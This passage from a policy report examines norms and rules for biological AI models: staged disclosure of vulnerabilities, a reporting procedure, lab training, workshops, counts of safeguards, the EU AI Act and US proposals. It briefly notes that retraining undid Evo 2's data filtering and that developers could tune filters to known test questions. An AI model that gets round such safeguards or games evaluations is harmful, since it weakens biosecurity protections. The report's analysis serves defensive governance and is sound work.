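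None of this affects developers who never submit a paper. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that many people building these tools do not care about publications and simply post their models online. For them, the funder, the employer and the website that hosts the model matter much more than any journal.

### Reproducibility and restraint

Scientists publish methods and data so that others can check the results and build on them, which matters as much in security research as in any other kind. Suppliers need evidence to judge warnings about their software, and independent researchers need test cases to develop better screening. Evidence also persuades people who suspect that others exaggerate the risks. Alexanian said on the podcast that signatories of the protein designers' commitments found the Paraphrase paper much more convincing than earlier warnings,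 many of which contained little data. Gitter therefore wanted openness to remain the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs.

The main argument for withholding sensitive results is that publication is permanent and reaches everyone. Information that seems harmless today may become dangerous when better tools appear. Imperiale questioned whether openness should still be the default, because potentially dangerous work has become cheaper and many more people can do it. He noted that scientists already accept limits on access to data about human subjects.

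The two sides can often agree if they consider each part of a paper separately. Readers usually need to know that a weakness existed, how serious it was and whether the repair worked. Far fewer need the test sequences or code, and those who do can apply for access. Richard Sever, who represented Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, thought authors could release information in stages and decide at each stage whether to reveal more. Brase replied that staged release is hard for something like a biological design tool, because a person either has the tool or does not.

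Controlled access to data slows other scientists down, as controlled access to models does. Non-disclosure terms could also make it harder for a critic to explain in public why a result is wrong.

How researchers consult reviewers affects the answers they get. EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, asked its outside experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily, while Diggans's reviewers did not. The narrower question may explain the difference, as Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale suggested, but the two groups were also judging very different things. A narrow question could miss risks that appear later, which matters for anything that can't be withdrawn once released. Researchers could ask about immediate risks first, then ask separately what future advance would change the answer. They should also decide in advance who has the final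 say, so that the most cautious reviewer does not get it automatically.

### If you find something worrying

A doctoral student testing a protein model might notice a result that suggests a safeguard does not work. The steps below are for cases where there is no immediate danger. If someone appears to be planning harm, or if hazardous material may be missing or released, the student should contact the emergency services and the institution's biosafety or security office at once.

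1. **Stop once you have enough to describe the problem.** Do not make anything in a laboratory to prove the point, and do not look for more serious versions on your own.
2. **Limit the copies.** Move the files to storage that only you and a responsible colleague can open. Keep the details out of group chats, public code sites and AI services that your institution has not approved for sensitive work.
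3. **Write a short summary without technical details.** State what kind of safeguard is affected, who might be at risk and who could fix it. You can then ask for help without spreading the dangerous part.
4. **Tell one responsible person locally.** In a university this may be the biosafety officer or the head of research security, and in a company the security team. If your supervisor has a stake in keeping the result quiet, go directly to that office. Ask for a reply by a particular date.
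5. **Contact the people who can repair it.** For DNA screening, start with the software's maker and IBBIS, which can involve other makers through the SBRC. For an AI model, contact its developer. If no repair is possible, ask your institution to approach the national public health or biosecurity authority. Send only the summary until you have agreed on a secure way to share the rest.
6. **Agree on a timetable in writing.** It should say who will repair the problem, who else needs to know and when you will discuss publication. Put in a date for reconsidering the plan if nothing has happened.
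7. **Have someone else test the repair.** They should use cases that the people who made the repair have not seen, and check that it does not block a lot of harmless work.
8. **Decide what to publish item by item.** For each dataset, method or piece of code, ask how much it would help defenders and how much effort it would save an attacker. Talk to the journal's editor before submitting, because peer reviewers may ask for whatever you leave out.
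9. **Say what you have withheld.** Explain why, who holds it, how to apply for access and when somebody will reconsider the restriction.

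## Training researchers and keeping the groups in contact

A doctoral student who finds a worrying result will probably handle it well only if someone has already explained the procedure. Most of that teaching has to happen in laboratories and companies, as part of ordinary work. The specialists who advise students also need regular contact with one another, because their knowledge of the tools goes out of date quickly.

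### What a group leader can do

Hattab's *Ten quick tips* divides risk assessment into three phases: identifying a risk, weighing it and revisiting the decision. A review board can do most of the weighing, but the group leader has to make sure that somebody spots risks and notices when an approved project has changed substantially. Hattab acknowledges that specialists still dispute how much AI adds to the danger, which is a good reason to keep the assessment short for the many groups whose work poses little risk.

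Researchers can start learning to identify misuse risks when they join a group. One research group, Dutton Lab (2026), promises in its written AI policy to introduce newcomers to the policy and to good practice with AI in their discipline. The policy deals with accuracy and honesty, but a group leader could easily add a page on misuse that lists the kinds of data and model capabilities that require a review, with an example of each and details of whom to ask. Newcomers could also run a planned project through *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web-based questionnaire for life scientists. The questionnaire dates from 2021, so a group that builds models should add questions about expected capabilities and sensitive training data.

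BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for people on the organisation's courses, offers a simpler check. Before creating a dataset, tool or benchmark, students should ask who would benefit if it became public and find out whether biosecurity professionals would use it. This advice is useful for enthusiastic beginners, who may assume that a project meant for defence must be safe. A test of some dangerous ability could help attackers even if no defenders use it.

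Laboratory meetings are the natural place to discuss risks and benefits informally. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, a group leader recalls that conversations at meals turned from the team's projects to coding agents. The leader decided the laboratory needed a formal policy and developed it with the team over several months. Doctoral students worried most that AI would leave them less room to develop skills slowly, a concern the leader might have missed if writing the policy alone. The policy covered AI in general, but the same approach suits biosecurity because the people who do the daily work know which rules their colleagues would ignore.

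The group needs records for the third phase. Dutton Lab tells its researchers to document the settings, prompts and version of each AI tool so that others can reproduce the work. The group could also use this log to see when a project changed. Suppose a group gets approval to predict which enzymes survive heat, and six months later gives the task to an agent that can also design new proteins. A dated entry makes it easy to spot that the project has gained an ability nobody reviewed. A group with sensitive data should also record who holds copies of the data and the weights, and should store the log securely.

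Every group needs a named adviser from outside the project, though small laboratories can share one. Students depend on their supervisors for references and sometimes for visas, so they need someone else to approach if the supervisor is the problem. At a company, a confidentiality agreement may stop an employee from asking an outside biologist whether a result matters, so the company can choose an outside specialist in advance and tell staff in writing that they may consult that person.

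All of this takes time, so people need credit for it. A group leader can include the hours in a grant budget and describe the work in reference letters. A company can make sure a product team doesn't lose its bonus for delaying a release to investigate a safety concern.

### More people in the laboratory

Someone who learns only about misuse may still cause an accident. GovAI wants more attention paid to accidents. It uses the term "gray zone" for hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials at the edges of the usual safety rules.

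No one knows yet how many such people AI will bring in. In the trial with 153 novices, the AI models of mid-2025 helped only a little, which may mean that few newcomers will manage advanced work. But someone who tries a difficult procedure with a chatbot's encouragement may fail at it and still get infected, and a hobbyist at home would lack the safety training and equipment that the trial provided.

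The same precautions often help prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse. GovAI points out that keeping track of dangerous materials makes theft harder and also keeps them away from untrained people. Updating the freezer inventory is therefore a good use of a group leader's time. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, can also reveal work that breaks the rules.

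GovAI gives priority to four measures:

- **Certificates for access.** People would need evidence of biosafety training or standards before they could use AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. This would give small laboratories a reason to improve, but it could also exclude the ones that most need help unless the training is cheap and available locally.
- **A register of incidents and near misses involving AI.** It would build on existing schemes, such as the one for laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens in the United States. An entry might describe an AI-written protocol with a wrong disinfection step that a technician caught in time. Laboratories will report such things only if they trust that nobody will punish them for it.
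- **Checks by insurers, funders and investors.** These could reach private companies that do not depend on government grants.
- **Containment standards for automated laboratories.** They would include conditions under which an experiment stops until a person has reviewed it.

AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory run by AI agents, shows why the last measure matters. Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether the laboratory had enough human oversight. Turner also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, since an automated laboratory could run perfectly and still make something it should not. Stop conditions should therefore cover hazardous requests as well as broken instruments.

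US rules on accidents are already changing. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) followed six regional listening sessions with researchers, safety staff and the public, and the comment period closed on 19 October. The agency accepts that institutions will need guidance and plans to publish materials on how biosafety committees work. A lesson on AI-written protocols could easily be added to those materials, although hobbyists with no connection to a funded institution would probably never see it.

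### Whether training changes conduct

No published study appears to have measured whether biosecurity training changes how people build, use or release biological AI models. Jeffrey Gray, who taught the biosecurity module at Johns Hopkins, told Rosetta Commons that students found the subject fascinating and debated it eagerly. Their interest is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how they will act years later, when they are under pressure to finish a paper.

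In the 2022 survey of biologists, far more respondents had training on accidents than on the release of dangerous information, but almost the same share met their own standard for each risk (7 of 25 for accidents and 8 of 28 for information release). This suggests that a course alone may achieve little where people lack time or a reason to act. It does not establish that training fails, because the groups were small and faced different risks.

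Calls for more training nonetheless go further than the evidence supports. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, the product of an international dialogue between experts, includes a proposal that governments encourage investors to provide biosecurity training to AI start-ups as a condition of funding. A one-hour slide presentation could easily meet that condition.

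A university could test the effect of its training at little cost. If it has 20 groups to train, it could train ten chosen at random this term and the rest next term. Before the second ten are trained, it could count how many groups in each half consult the adviser before they train a model or release data. It could also send every group the same invented project plan with a hidden problem and see which groups notice it. With 20 groups, it could detect only a large effect, so several universities would need to pool their results to detect a modest one.

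### A specialist who joins the community

Rosetta Commons, a consortium of protein-design laboratories, tried putting a policy specialist among its scientists. Samuel Curtis, who had studied biochemistry and then global affairs, became its first biosecurity fellow in May 2024. He attended a training camp on protein modelling, shadowed a postdoctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins and sat in on laboratory meetings. He also asked scientists how they would define a risky tool and what research or institutions would help them deal with one.

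This produced the survey of protein designers, the teaching module and the workshop in Washington described earlier. Rosetta Commons (2025) also sent the US government a public comment that drew on the survey, a roundtable and a conference workshop. The consortium's licensing income and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the post. In June 2025 the consortium advertised a second post, which offered 12 months of remote work, money for laboratory visits and freedom for the fellow to set the agenda (Rosetta Commons, 2025).

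An embedded specialist can hear doubts that scientists might not express to an official, and can learn the tools well enough to avoid useless proposals. But one person cannot closely follow more than 100 laboratories, and this community does not include most developers of general-purpose models. The contacts may also end when the fellow leaves. Rosetta Commons has published the fellow's outputs but no comparison of how laboratories behaved before and after.

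### Workshops

A workshop can bring in a wider range of people for a day or two. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) covers a roundtable in Washington, and *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later meeting there, held by RAND and the organisation Helena. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a fourth meeting, at a US national laboratory.

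| Workshop | Who came | What it produced | Organisers and known funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 11 February 2025 | About 25 experts from government, industry and research, from advanced industrial economies | Eight proposed actions | RAND and NTI |
| Washington, 12 June 2025 | More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government, including congressional staff | A report with five policy options | Federation of American Scientists, with money from the Future of Life Institute |
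| Washington, 14–15 January 2026 | 22 people, including AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists | Safeguards with draft plans for carrying them out | RAND and Helena |
| Livermore, California, 18–19 March 2026 | People from government, defence, industry and universities | A summary, and an attendee's proposals for US–China cooperation | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |

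The recommendations overlap a great deal. Participants in both Paris and Washington in 2025 wanted better measurement of what AI adds, controlled access to risky capabilities and more sharing of information between AI and biosecurity specialists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers tend to invite people who already work on the problem. The discussions would have been less comfortable but probably more useful if they had included protein designers who distrust access limits and virologists who doubt that AI helps attackers.

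Funders can also shape a discussion. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and a member of its staff wrote one of the three background papers for the June roundtable. The Federation of American Scientists discloses this and states that the report does not necessarily reflect the funder's views. An organiser could go further by also commissioning a background paper from a sceptic.

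Another weakness is that research and meeting reports come out slowly. In June 2025, one participant complained that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and had used AI models from 2022. The reports on the Paris and June meetings each took about seven months to come out. A one-page note within a week of each meeting would help participants more, even if the polished report followed later.

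RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* lists eight actions from the Paris meeting. They include forming "coalitions of the willing" and investing in risk measurement, but it would be hard to tell whether either had been done. Teams at the January 2026 workshop had the more useful task of specifying who would be responsible for each safeguard, what it depended on and how it might fail. No published follow-up appears to show which proposals from any of these meetings have been carried out, so there is no good evidence that the meetings changed conduct.

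### Bodies that keep meeting

A standing body can revisit questions as AI tools change. NTI started one in 2024, when more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers attended the first meeting of what is now the AIxBio Global Forum, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. NTI reported that participants saw no existing global platform for sharing good practice and wanted to include countries without advanced AI. One participant said that gaining the benefits of AI would require investment, but the risks would arise without any.

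NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* shows whom the forum has reached. Its 43 signatories include people at institutions in China, India and Nigeria, a wider spread than the protein designers' 2024 commitments achieved. Only one signatory listed an affiliation with a leading developer of general-purpose AI, Anthropic, and one came from a DNA supplier. The statement describes the danger and calls on governments, companies and others to work together. It was easier to sign than the protein designers' text because it contains no promises about the signatories' own work.

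The forum has since taken on more specific tasks, including publishing a survey of new developments every six months. NTI reports that two technical working groups have brought together more than 50 experts from major AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. These groups may do more than another statement would to fill the gap in the list of signatories.

IBBIS and the Frontier Model Forum have narrower roles. IBBIS works mainly with the makers of DNA screening software. At the Frontier Model Forum, large AI companies can discuss weaknesses they would not reveal in public, but the academic groups that build most biological AI models are not members. An outside biosecurity specialist at the Forum's meetings would be a modest check on the companies' own interests.

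Standing bodies need steady funding, and much of it comes from a few sources. Sentinel Bio helped fund the Rosetta fellowship and endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations, and one of its staff signed the forum's statement. This isn't improper, but if a few funders changed their priorities, several points of contact could disappear at once.

### Working on the same problem

Some organisers hold biosecurity sessions at conferences that AI researchers already attend. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists 6 talks and 32 posters for a session in San Diego on 6 December 2025, at one of the largest AI research conferences. The organisers wanted specialists in AI, synthetic biology, policy and ethics to attend. Young researchers get a publication from such a session, which is a practical advantage over a policy workshop. However, it probably attracts few bench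 scientists, and even a promising method still needs someone to adopt it.

Joint defensive projects provide the best evidence that contact between the groups changes what people do, because the Paraphrase Project ended with repaired screening software that others could test. However, this is only one case, and it may offer little guidance on how to persuade a reluctant company.

Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio is another possible tool for DNA suppliers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how it puts a watermark, or hidden identifying pattern, into AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier that could detect the watermark would learn something about where an order came from. SynthID Bio is still a proof of concept, and it would work well only if many developers marked their designs and many suppliers checked for the marks. Neither the presence nor the absence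 of a watermark would show whether a design was safe.

Even a well-chosen group can leave out people it needs. Edward You represented the FBI in the work that led to the 2010 US guidance on screening synthetic DNA. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (You, 2026), he recalls that participants knew a lot about biology, public health, security and the new industry. They made good progress on what customers were ordering but much less on why they were ordering it. He would now add people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors. Work on managed access to AI models may also need people from other fields, since a bank's fraud investigator might know more than a virologist about spotting a false identity.

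### Across borders

People can download an open-weight model in any country, so a country's own norms only partly protect it. The United States and China matter most because of their large AI industries. Their governments distrust each other, so much of the contact happens through unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track II talks. Participants in the Washington roundtable thought such talks could still improve safety when formal negotiations were slow.

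The dialogue behind the INHR/CNAS recommendations is a good example. INHR, based in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, bring together retired generals, diplomats and technical experts from 13 countries, mainly to discuss military AI. The charity Founders Pledge funded this wider dialogue. A working group on AI and biology began in May 2024 and later met in Geneva, in Shanghai and online. Fifteen organisations endorsed its 20 recommendations, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. No leading AI company endorsed them, and CNAS does not make institutional endorsements.

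Many of the recommendations are general, but one is easy to act on: each government would name an agency as its official technical contact for safety and security problems involving AI and biology. An official in Beijing who learned of a dangerous model would then know whom to call in Washington, and vice versa. The recommendations also include using safe substitutes in tests wherever a laboratory experiment might create something dangerous. That would make joint work easier, because neither side would have to share hazardous details.

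In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith builds on discussions at the Livermore workshop. He proposes that the United States monitor online communities for dangerous biological AI projects and be willing to exchange intelligence with China. He also proposes shared standards for screening work on dangerous agents in commercial and research laboratories, though he expects objections to their reach. Intelligence sharing looks harder to start with, since a warning can reveal how an agency got its information. Shared screening standards would reveal less, but each government would want to know that the other was applying them.

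Officials have shown small signs of interest. Teran notes that remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, after a summit between the two countries in May 2026 pointed to possible government cooperation. The remarks fall well short of an agreement. The forum's organisers have also taken their statement to Geneva. NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) announced an event there for countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

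The most practical project so far is a working group on how to test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. NTI launched it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with offices in China and Singapore, and with technical advice from SecureBio. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that design or run such tests. They already face the same technical problems, and companies use test results when deciding whether to restrict a model. If Chinese and American testers ran the same harmless task on the same open model and got very different results, they would have a specific disagreement to resolve.

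None of these exchanges has published evidence that a laboratory or company in either country changed its practice as a result. The contact-point proposal would be easy to test. Once each government had named an agency, one agency could send the other a fictional report about a harmless organism, time the reply and check whether the report had reached anyone with the authority to act.

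## Checking whether the norms are followed, and when to make them binding

The simplest check on whether developers take precautions is to measure what share of biological AI models have any safeguard against misuse. Epoch AI has done this twice. People usually quote the results as 3% and 1.5%, but both figures are easy to misread.

### Counting safeguards

Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (2025) that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the International AI Safety Report 2026, puts what appears to be the same result at 3% of 375 models, or about 11.

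The lower figure, which Hanke and colleagues cite as fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models, comes from a larger database that Epoch AI published in 2026. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 38 (3.2%) had a documented safeguard. About 21 of those 38 were leading general-purpose models, nearly all of which have safeguards. Among the 1,170 or so models outside that group, only 17 (1.4%) had any.

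These counts do not show that safeguards became half as common. Villalobos and Atanasov favoured models at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact, and the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The later search started from about 34,000 papers and tried to include obscure models. The researchers also counted risk evaluations as safeguards in 2025 but recorded them separately in 2026.

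The true number of safeguards could be somewhat higher. For the 2026 database, a language model extracted details from each paper, and staff then checked every safeguard it had found. They did not check most of the models for which it had found none, so they would not have caught safeguards it missed there. The count might also leave out developers that described their access controls only on a website.

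Epoch AI counted safeguards whether or not they worked. Of the 17 specialised models, about 11 had safety training after their main training, 6 had sensitive data left out of their training, and only one filtered requests or results during use. The retraining of Evo 2 showed that other people can undo data filtering once a model's weights are open.

A developer whose model has no safeguards has not necessarily broken a norm, because many models, such as one that rejects blurred microscope images, need none. The protein designers' 2024 commitments call for limits on access only when a developer has identified a meaningful risk. Chan and colleagues give a low risk rating to tools that analyze data or pick promising molecules out of large collections. The Frontier Model Forum likewise sets aside many tools that only classify, interpret or check the quality of data.

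It is more worrying that so few developers report looking for risks. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 12 of the specialised models had a documented risk assessment and about 9 had a risk-related test. The developer of a harmless model could meet this norm with two sentences explaining why the model needs no further assessment. Some developers probably considered the risks without writing anything down, but an outsider cannot tell them apart from those who never considered them.

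### The Global Risk Index

Safeguards matter most on dangerous tools, so someone first has to identify those tools. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to do this with the Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the method. The researchers collected 1,131 tools from published papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches, and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. They then picked out 367 that might have frontier capabilities and narrowed these to 57 that covered a variety of tasks and designs.

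RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* combined two scores for each of the 57 tools, one for its misuse-relevant capabilities and one for its maturity and availability. A tool can therefore score highly because it does something worrying, because it works well and is easy to get, or both. The index rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools could help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source.

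The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so the 23% figure does not show what share of all biological tools is dangerous. The finding about openness should also be read with caution, because availability contributes to the score, which made open tools more likely to reach the red group. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence by reporting that misuse potential and ease of access were uncorrelated, which suggests that developers were not restricting the more dangerous tools.

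The index is a structured judgement of the tools, not a laboratory test. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper evaluations and red-teaming for the priority tools. The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory to assess new tools continuously. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own model's risk, though RAND warns that the result will not be a safety certificate.

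Nobody appears to have published how many of the 13 red tools have safeguards, which would be the most useful number. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Epoch AI also keeps its detailed safeguard data private, although researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. Both have good reasons, because a public list of dangerous, unprotected tools would help people find tools to misuse. But a trusted group with access to both datasets could publish the total without naming any tool. Finding that 11 of the 13 had no safeguards, for example, would be much stronger evidence about the norms than the figure for all 1,196 models.

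### Tracking what developers say

*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) describes a much simpler project, a spreadsheet of developers' own statements with 10 to 20 examples from biological design tools and other AI models. One tab lists each tool's type, how people get access to it and which precautions its developer reports. Another gives the developer's exact words.

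The precautions include acknowledging dual use, consulting experts, filtering training data, testing for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. For AlphaFold 3, the compilers recorded a statement on dual use, expert advice on risk, evaluations and community consultations. Google DeepMind itself mentions more than 50 domain experts, so readers can see what the compilers' label refers to.

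The compilers meant the spreadsheet mainly as a guide for developers who do not know what to write, and it works well for that. It is weaker as a check on conduct because it counts a stock disclaimer and a serious evaluation as one action each. Entries can also mislead if nobody maintains them. The compilers describe AlphaFold 3 as running on a secure server, but academics can also download its weights. The version they describe dates from July 2025.

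A university could keep a similar spreadsheet for its own models, with extra columns for the evidence behind each statement, who checked it and when. One staff member could maintain it in a few hours a month.

### Measures an institution could use, and how people could game them

An institution has to judge its norms by measuring conduct, because attacks are so rare that a careless university would almost certainly have the same record as a careful one. But anyone whose funding or reputation depends on a measure has a reason to make the number look good.

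| Measure | How people could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects needing a risk-benefit review that had one before training began | Describe a project so that it seems not to need a review | Have an outsider check a random sample of unreported projects |
| Share of released models with a published evaluation | Choose a test that is bound to give a reassuring result | Have an outside specialist approve the test in advance |
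| Share of hazardous requests that a hosted model blocks | Block nearly everything, or adjust the filter to known test questions | Report blocked routine requests too, and keep most questions private |
| Share of synthetic DNA orders placed with suppliers that screen | Make the DNA in-house, or ask a partner to order it | Include DNA from machines and partners |
| Time taken to decide on reviews and access requests | Restart the clock by asking for more information, or reject hard cases quickly | Count from the first application, and publish rejections and appeals |
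| Time taken to respond to reported concerns | Discourage people from reporting anything | Survey staff anonymously, and never reward a low number of reports |

The first measure shows why sampling matters. Suppose a university trains 40 biological models in a year. Researchers report four of them as needing a review, and all four get one, so the official rate is 100%. An outside specialist then reads the plans for ten of the other 36 and finds one that should also have had a review. If the sample is typical, researchers missed three or four projects, and the real rate is a little over half. A sample of ten gives a very rough estimate, but it is much more informative than the official figure.

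The quality of an evaluation matters as much as whether it took place. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares two older sets of questions with the troubleshooting test on which o3 matched virologists. Epoch AI considers the troubleshooting test much more informative because it covers practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks. A company that ran only the older tests could still truthfully say it had evaluated its model.

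Measures of blocking reveal real differences between hosted models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous queries, while the most cautious refused almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused less than half. But a model that refused every question about biology would also get a perfect score for caution, so SecureBio also measures unnecessary refusals. Wintermute and colleagues published only two paired examples from their refusal test and restricted access to the full set of 107 tasks, in line with accepted practice in biosecurity research. Restricting access should also make it harder for developers to prepare for the test.

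Someone must also have the time and authority to act on the results. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a useful model, in which companies that sign the code divide the work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and giving independent assurance. They must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. In a university, the head of research could oversee risk, each group leader could own the risk of their project, the biosafety office could provide support, and an outside specialist could do the checking. A university could appear to comply by giving someone a title but no time for the work, so its annual report should state the hours and the budget.

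### What European law requires

In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice supports a binding law, the AI Act. The Act sets basic documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could seriously harm public health, safety or society as a whole, its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk. A model falls into this category automatically if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add others. The code explains how companies can meet their duties, and it includes biological attacks and accidents among the systemic risks.

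These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) adds that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, as EUbusiness notes.

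Enforcement has started slowly. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and the resources.

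Companies have a lot of freedom in how they comply. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that their biological evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. Companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, although approved users may get more help with biology than the public does. Officials see little of what happens inside a company after a worrying result. GovAI wants companies to evaluate trusted access separately, report uplift in a standard format and state in advance what they will do at each capability threshold.

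### The specialised models that fall outside

The Act probably does not apply to most specialised biological models, even though its drafters clearly had biological risks in mind. To be in the stricter group, a model must count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest two signs that a model is general-purpose: its training used more than 10²³ computing operations, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

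Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, applies the two tests to the largest version of the protein model ESM3. Its training took about 10²⁴ operations, so it passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on whether a protein sequence counts as language. Hopkins argues that the guidelines don't require the language to be human, and that the Commission could simply confirm that protein and DNA sequences qualify. The Commission could instead use a separate provision for exceptionally general models, since ESM3 handles many different protein tasks.

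Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) would also like the law to cover ESM3, but they conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it currently does not in any meaningful way. The guidelines' reason for the language test is that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. They exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems. The Act is less clear. Its criteria for systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of data, which would be odd if no biological model could qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

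Even if protein sequences count as language, the 10²³ threshold might miss the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 10²⁴ operations to this small open version, while Hopkins attributes them to the large one. Hopkins is probably right. A common estimate of training operations multiplies a model's parameters by the number of pieces of training data and then by six. For the open version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion pieces of data, this gives about 6.5 × 10²¹, far below the threshold. A rule based on computing power could therefore cover only the large version, which runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests.

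### Current proposals in the United States

The United States has less binding law on this than the EU. In June 2026, Hanke and colleagues wrote that no legally binding requirements existed for reducing the misuse risks of biological models, and the research policy issued in July mostly exempts computational work. The closest new measure is an executive order of 2 June 2026, which directs agencies to set up a classified testing process (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026, *The time window before biological AI spreads*). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release.

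The order is about cybersecurity, and Trump and colleagues doubt that the same arrangement would suit biology. Companies can often repair software within weeks, but a biological assessment can take months. Trump and colleagues would therefore end the delay when a specific task is finished, such as updating DNA synthesis screening, rather than after a fixed number of days. They also want independent auditors and public health laboratories to have access, and the developer to publish what changed. Otherwise a company could use a safety delay to protect its market position.

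In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the government to develop a standard set of tests for capabilities of concern, ways to verify that safeguards work, and tools to detect sensitive data in training sets. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures, among them protecting risky biological tools and datasets. Steph Guerra, the proposal's lead author, told Owens in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" but that protection needs several layers.

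*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological tools and DNA synthesis. It also covers proposals for legislation and developers' legal liability for biological harm. Separating these problems is sensible because a law that works for a company with its own servers may be useless for a file that anyone can copy.

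### The case for binding rules

Voluntary norms work only on people who care about them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that capabilities once limited to state programmes are increasingly available to new actors. If so, a growing share of the people the norms need to reach have no colleagues, funders or journals to disapprove of them. A binding rule on developers would not restrain these people directly, but it could reduce what careless developers make available to them.

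Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2024 that voluntary assessment would not be enough. Their proposed replacement, as summarised in ScienceBlog's *AI in Biology*, includes evaluations before release, safe substitute tests and oversight of who releases model weights, and would apply only to advanced, high-risk models.

Counts of safeguards give their argument some support. Nearly all leading general-purpose models now have safeguards, but very few specialised models do. Companies were adding safeguards well before the EU could fine anyone, so law is not the main reason. The companies have large budgets, run their own servers and have reputations to protect. Most specialised models come from universities, which have fewer of these resources and pressures, so waiting for them to copy the companies may not work.

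A binding rule would also help careful developers, who would no longer lose credit for a discovery to rivals that skip the evaluation.

### The case for caution

The evidence of danger is still limited. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found that much of it was speculative or used weak methods, and that it showed no immediate risk from the models of the time. Some of this assessment is now out of date, because AI-designed bacteriophages have since worked and general-purpose models have matched virologists on a difficult test. But the largest laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure, so the case for urgent rules still depends heavily on forecasts.

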